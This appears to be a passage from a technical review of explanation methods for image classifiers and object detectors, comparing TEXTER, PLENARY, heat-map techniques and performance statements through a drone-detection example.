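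Sammani and Deligiannis train a small network to translate text into the numbers that an image classifier uses internally. Its only training examples are the names of the classifier's 1,000 classes, so it needs no human explanations. As a language model writes a sentence about an image, the program steers it towards words whose translation resembles the classifier's numbers for that image. For a turtle that a classifier had labelled as a volcano, the sentence mentioned "a bright red glow". Sammani and Deligiannis infer that changes of colour can mislead the classifier, which someone could check by recolouring the picture.

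The program writes several sentences and keeps the one that CLIP scores as the best fit for the image, so the final choice depends on what is visible, whether or not the classifier used it. CLIP also provides one of the test scores, which favours the new method in that part of the comparison. The new method beats the earlier ones by about two points on that score. Some sentences are wrong, such as one that describes a tree frog's head as "covered by a green lizard".

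Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, who also made VX-CODE, raised a related objection in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026). They argue that methods without human training examples often describe whatever is most prominent in the picture. For a cat on some cushions, one such method gave "cushions" as the reason for the label "cat", while their own method, TEXTER, gave "whisker spots". TEXTER finds the six internal features that contributed most to the label, generates an artificial picture that activates them strongly, and chooses the phrases that best fit that picture instead of the original photograph.

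The artificial pictures preserve much of what the classifiers relied on. Three of the five classifiers gave them the original label at least 83% of the time, one did so 80% of the time, and the weakest managed 48%. The evidence for the phrases is less convincing. The main test measures how well they fit TEXTER's own artificial pictures, which favours TEXTER over methods that describe the photograph. Even so, the differences are small. For the classifier ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, the rival method 0.207, and phrases picked at random 0.205. An appendix adds a more independent test, which removes or inserts the image regions matching the phrases.

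TEXTER's explanations are also limited by its list of possible phrases. For each class, a language model generates 100 phrases from the class name alone, and a vision-language model adds 30 based on the image. When a classifier labeled a water snake as a stick insect, TEXTER explained the error with "slender antennae". That may be the real reason, but any list of phrases about stick insects would include antennae. TEXTER can also explain a class that the model did not predict, so an adapted version could be used to find evidence of "person" in the picture of the hiker, but its explanation could include the shadow only if the list contained a phrase about shadows.

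*PLENARY* (Kaczmarek-Majer and Díaz Rodríguez, 2022) combines explanations of single predictions with the fuzzy sentences used for performance statements. It first uses SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to each prediction, then summarises the contributions over many predictions in linguistic protoforms. The paper tests this on speech recordings from patients with bipolar disorder and on survey data about mental health, and reports that the sentences significantly improve understanding of the model. For the drone, such a sentence might be "in most misses, a steep camera angle strongly lowers the predicted chance of detection". As in the tests on real driving images, SHAP would explain a second model that predicts misses from the recorded conditions, not the detector itself.

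### The techniques side by side

| Technique | Question answered | One image or many | Access needed | Data needed | How to check a claim | Main way to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance statement | How well does the detector do under this condition? | Many | Final boxes and scores | Correct boxes, recorded conditions | Count results on new images | The condition merely accompanies the real cause |
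| D-RISE map | Which regions support this box and label? | One | Candidate boxes with class probabilities | An image and a target box | Hide or restore the regions | The viewer supplies the wrong reason |
| DExT maps | Which pixels affect the label or one edge? | One | Gradients | An image and a box | Change the pixels; compare with an untrained network | The pattern owes little to training |
| TIDE categories | What kind of error is it? | One, or totals for many | Final boxes and scores | Correct boxes | Apply the rules again | The name suggests the wrong faulty part |
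| Component diagnosis | Which step lost the object? | One, or totals for many | All internal boxes and scores | Correct boxes | Change that step and test again | Results from one dataset may not hold in another |
| TEXTER phrases | Which features favour this label? | One | The classifier's internal features | An image, phrases, training images | Change the feature in the image | A plausible phrase may not be the reason |
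| PLENARY sentence | Which inputs usually influence the predictions? | Many | A model that SHAP can analyse | A table of inputs | Recalculate on new data | It may describe a substitute model |

### What happens and why

Fraternali and colleagues regard the two main approaches as complementary. Developers can look inside the model for the part that fails, or look for properties of the input that are associated with failure. Few have time to do both, so they still need to know which approach to trust for which decision.

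The argument for performance statements is that they can be tested and found false. Anyone with the detector and 100 new overhead pictures can check the claim that it finds 30% of people seen from above, without knowing how it works. Someone who claims that the detector "looks for shadows" can point to a hot region on a heat map. Insertion and deletion tests can confirm that the region matters in that image, but they don't test whether it matters because of a shadow.

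However, a condition can be correlated with failure without causing it. Suppose the testers filmed all 40 people from overhead at noon, when shadows are short, and the detector needs long ones. The detector would then do much better from overhead in the evening, but the statement would wrongly discourage the operator from flying overhead. This is less of a problem in a simulation like the one in the drone study, where the testers varied the camera angle independently of the other conditions.

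Heat maps made with masks have a similar strength, because the program changes the image and observes the effect, which shows more than a correlation. But the detector was probably never trained on pictures with half their cells blacked out, and it may react to the blackened cells as well as to the loss of what they cover. Each map also concerns a single image, so the viewer has to judge whether shadows matter for other hikers.

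Petsiuk and colleagues averaged the heat maps for each class to get beyond single images. The average for sinks was hot above the box, and they realised that the detector was using the tap, which the labellers had not counted as part of the sink. This would not help much with the hiker, because the averages include only objects that the detector found, and few of the people it found would be seen from overhead. The developer would first need to know that the detector misses people seen from overhead, which they can learn from a performance statement, and then average the maps for those missed people.

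The developer could then test the shadow idea by rendering 200 close overhead scenes twice, with and without the shadow. If the detector found 60 people with shadows and 58 without, the idea would be wrong, however convincing the map looked. If it found 60 and 20, the developer could write a better statement: "close up from nearly overhead, the detector finds 30% of people with a clear shadow and 10% without". An operator could use this to judge how much a cloudy sky adds to the risk. An engineer would still have to find out why the detector needs the shadow.
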